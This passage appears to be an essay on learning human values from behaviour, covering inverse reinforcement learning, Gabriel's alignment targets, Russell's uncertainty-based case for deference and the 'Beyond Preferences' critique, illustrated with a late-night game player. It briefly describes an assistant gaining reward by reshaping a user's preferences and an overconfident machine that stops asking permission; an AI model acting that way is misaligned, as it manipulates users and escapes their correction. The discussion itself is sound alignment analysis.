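A model with two levels fits striving players better than a single reward with an added feature for close contests. In the two-level model, a person chooses a game for the sake of the struggle, then adopts its goal and pursues that alone. The single reward predicts the wrong play. Suppose a table tennis player's reward is 1 for winning and 2 for a close match. A player leading 10–4 should then start giving points away. Striving players seldom do this, because the struggle they enjoy depends on trying to win.

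Evidence about the upper level has to come from choices outside the match, such as whom the player challenges and which difficulty setting they pick. Refusing to cheat would be ambiguous evidence, because an achievement player may feel that a dishonest win doesn't count. A more informative question would be whether the player would rather lose a close match or win an easy one. Researchers who record only what happens within a game cannot learn this preference, however good their algorithm.

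The distinction between temporary goals and considered values applies to many of the experiments on games. Players of the highway game, for instance, may have cared about points only while the round lasted. Their goal was not an error, so correcting for biases should leave it in place, even though it is the wrong goal to serve once the game is over.

Nguyen recognises that people don't always give up such temporary goals. He warns of value capture, in which a simple score, such as a daily step count, replaces the richer aim it was meant to serve. Someone who began walking for their health may end up pacing the bedroom at midnight to reach 10,000 steps. An algorithm would infer a large reward for steps both from this person's behaviour and from that of someone who treats the count as a game and could give it up tomorrow.

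### Preferences, interests and values

If behaviour reveals only some of what matters to people, a machine that serves them needs another target. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six possible targets. Two of them, instructions and intentions, depend on what a person says or means. The other four can be applied to the quest player, who in this case stays up until two most nights, doesn't realise how much this is harming their work, and has promised to help the guild on Friday.

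| Target | Gabriel's definition, in short | What an assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour shows I prefer | Sign the player up for another quest at midnight |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if rational and informed | Stop at midnight, if the player would want that on knowing the cost |
| Interests | What is objectively best for me | Protect the player's sleep, even if they would knowingly trade it for the game |
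| Values | What I or my society think is morally right | Make sure the player keeps the promise on Friday |

Gabriel acknowledges several advantages of revealed preferences: the data are available, economists have studied the approach thoroughly, and a machine can respond to them in real time without waiting for orders. But some preferences harm the people who hold them, and some people want to harm or control others. People also adapt to hardship, so someone who has never had much may ask for little, and a machine that relied on their choices would help keep them in hardship. Choices also provide little evidence of what people want in situations they rarely face, such as emergencies. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants (2024)* describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

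Informed preferences are free of errors of fact and reasoning, and they come closest to considered values, but nobody can observe them directly. A well-informed person can also have cruel preferences. Interests have fewer of these problems, because people broadly agree that health, safety and friendship are good for them. However, something can be in my interest without my being entitled to it, such as stolen money.

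Gabriel prefers principles based on people's moral beliefs, which can leave room for choices and interests while limiting both. His definition of values is therefore moral, and narrower than what a player might endorse about how they spend their evenings. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them? (2024)* argues that his definition is hard to put into practice. It follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in treating values as the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely a means to something else. Researchers can then ask people which criteria they applied to particular choices. For the quest player, "I stayed because they were counting on me" would qualify, but "I stayed because the sword is useful" probably would not.

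### Behaviour as evidence

Stuart Russell, who helped to found IRL, gives the best case for continuing to learn from behaviour. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those are, and treat behaviour as the main source of information about them. He counts speech as behaviour, and his definition of preferences covers everything about the future that a person might care about.

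Russell treats a choice as fallible evidence of a preference, which distinguishes his view from revealed preference theory. He points out that when the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to a computer, some of his moves guaranteed defeat, and it would be silly to conclude that he wanted to lose. Tony's pizza and the polite boy's apple are no objection to Russell's view in principle, because a good observer would consider false beliefs and manners as possible explanations.

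Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to let people correct it. Suppose an assistant is considering moving the player to solo quests. It estimates a 60% chance that the change would be worth 4 to the player and a 40% chance that it would be worth −5. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 on average. If the assistant asks first, and the player accepts the change when it is good and refuses it when it is bad, the average rises to 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Asking is still better than acting at once as long as the player gives the wrong answer less than about 45% of the time.

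The argument depends on the machine being uncertain about the right things. If it is 99% sure that the change is good and thinks the player errs 5% of the time, acting at once is worth 3.91 and asking is worth about 3.76, so it doesn't ask. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, simulated observers that assumed the wrong flaw in the demonstrator became this confident while being wrong. The player's refusal can also have the same causes as their other behaviour, so someone who refuses at midnight may be defending a considered value or giving in to a temptation.

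Gabriel also objects that what people do, or even what they believe, doesn't settle what anyone ought to do, because they could be mistaken. Better inference can't answer this objection. Someone has to decide whose behaviour to learn from and which preferences to exclude. Russell could accept this and still say that a machine that has learned what people want would be much better able to follow any such decision.

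### The reasons behind a preference

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a more fundamental objection: preferences are the wrong thing to learn. A preference only ranks one option above another. People construct preferences from reasons, using concepts such as honesty, health and beauty that both describe and evaluate. Without those reasons, a machine can't predict which new options a person would endorse.

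They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The quest player judges each option separately for friendship, fun and fairness, weighs these judgements against one another if they can, and then acts. Ordinary IRL reduces the first two stages to a sum of weighted features, which requires that a loss in any value can be offset by enough of any other. It also requires the reward to depend only on the present situation. If the player promised on Monday to turn up on Friday, the reward can't reflect why turning up matters unless the researcher recorded the promise as part of the situation.

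People may sometimes have no fixed rate at which they would trade one value for another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and still not consider them equally good. If the options were equal, adding a small bonus to one should make the person choose it more often. With β = 1, a bonus of 1 unit would raise that option's share of choices from 50% to 73%. If the person is still torn after the bonus, the options may not be comparable, although very erratic choices would look much the same.

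Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think reward learning suits narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people willingly trade one consideration against another. For an assistant that helps someone over many years, they propose aiming instead for the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant would learn what its user wants, admit ignorance, leave hard choices to the user, let the user's values change without steering them, and refuse to harm others.

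The case against inferring values from behaviour alone is strongest when preferences change. If a player takes up painting and comes to care less about their guild, neither set of preferences is better informed than the other. A machine that serves only the player's current preferences may earn more reward by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy. No amount of past behaviour can show which changes are legitimate.

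Defenders of preferences have several replies. Hausman treats preferences as total evaluations that already include every reason affecting a choice, so in his sense the ranking leaves nothing out, although the reasons can't be recovered from it. Russell can reply similarly that preferences about whole futures can take promises into account. This makes the theory more general but learning more difficult, because a reward that may depend on an entire history is even harder to identify. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope to narrow the possibilities by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This assumption is plausible and would rule out the interpretation that a player steadily pursues what they hate, but it can't be derived from behaviour alone.

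Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by an assistant to agree on the standards it should meet, which means asking for judgements that may be careless, adaptive or influenced by whoever writes the questions. An assistant that respects someone's values still has to find out what they are. Comparing rides may be enough for a car, which has one passenger and a fairly narrow task. An assistant deciding whether to wake the quest player for Friday's raid would need to know about the promise, the lost sleep and what the player thinks of both.
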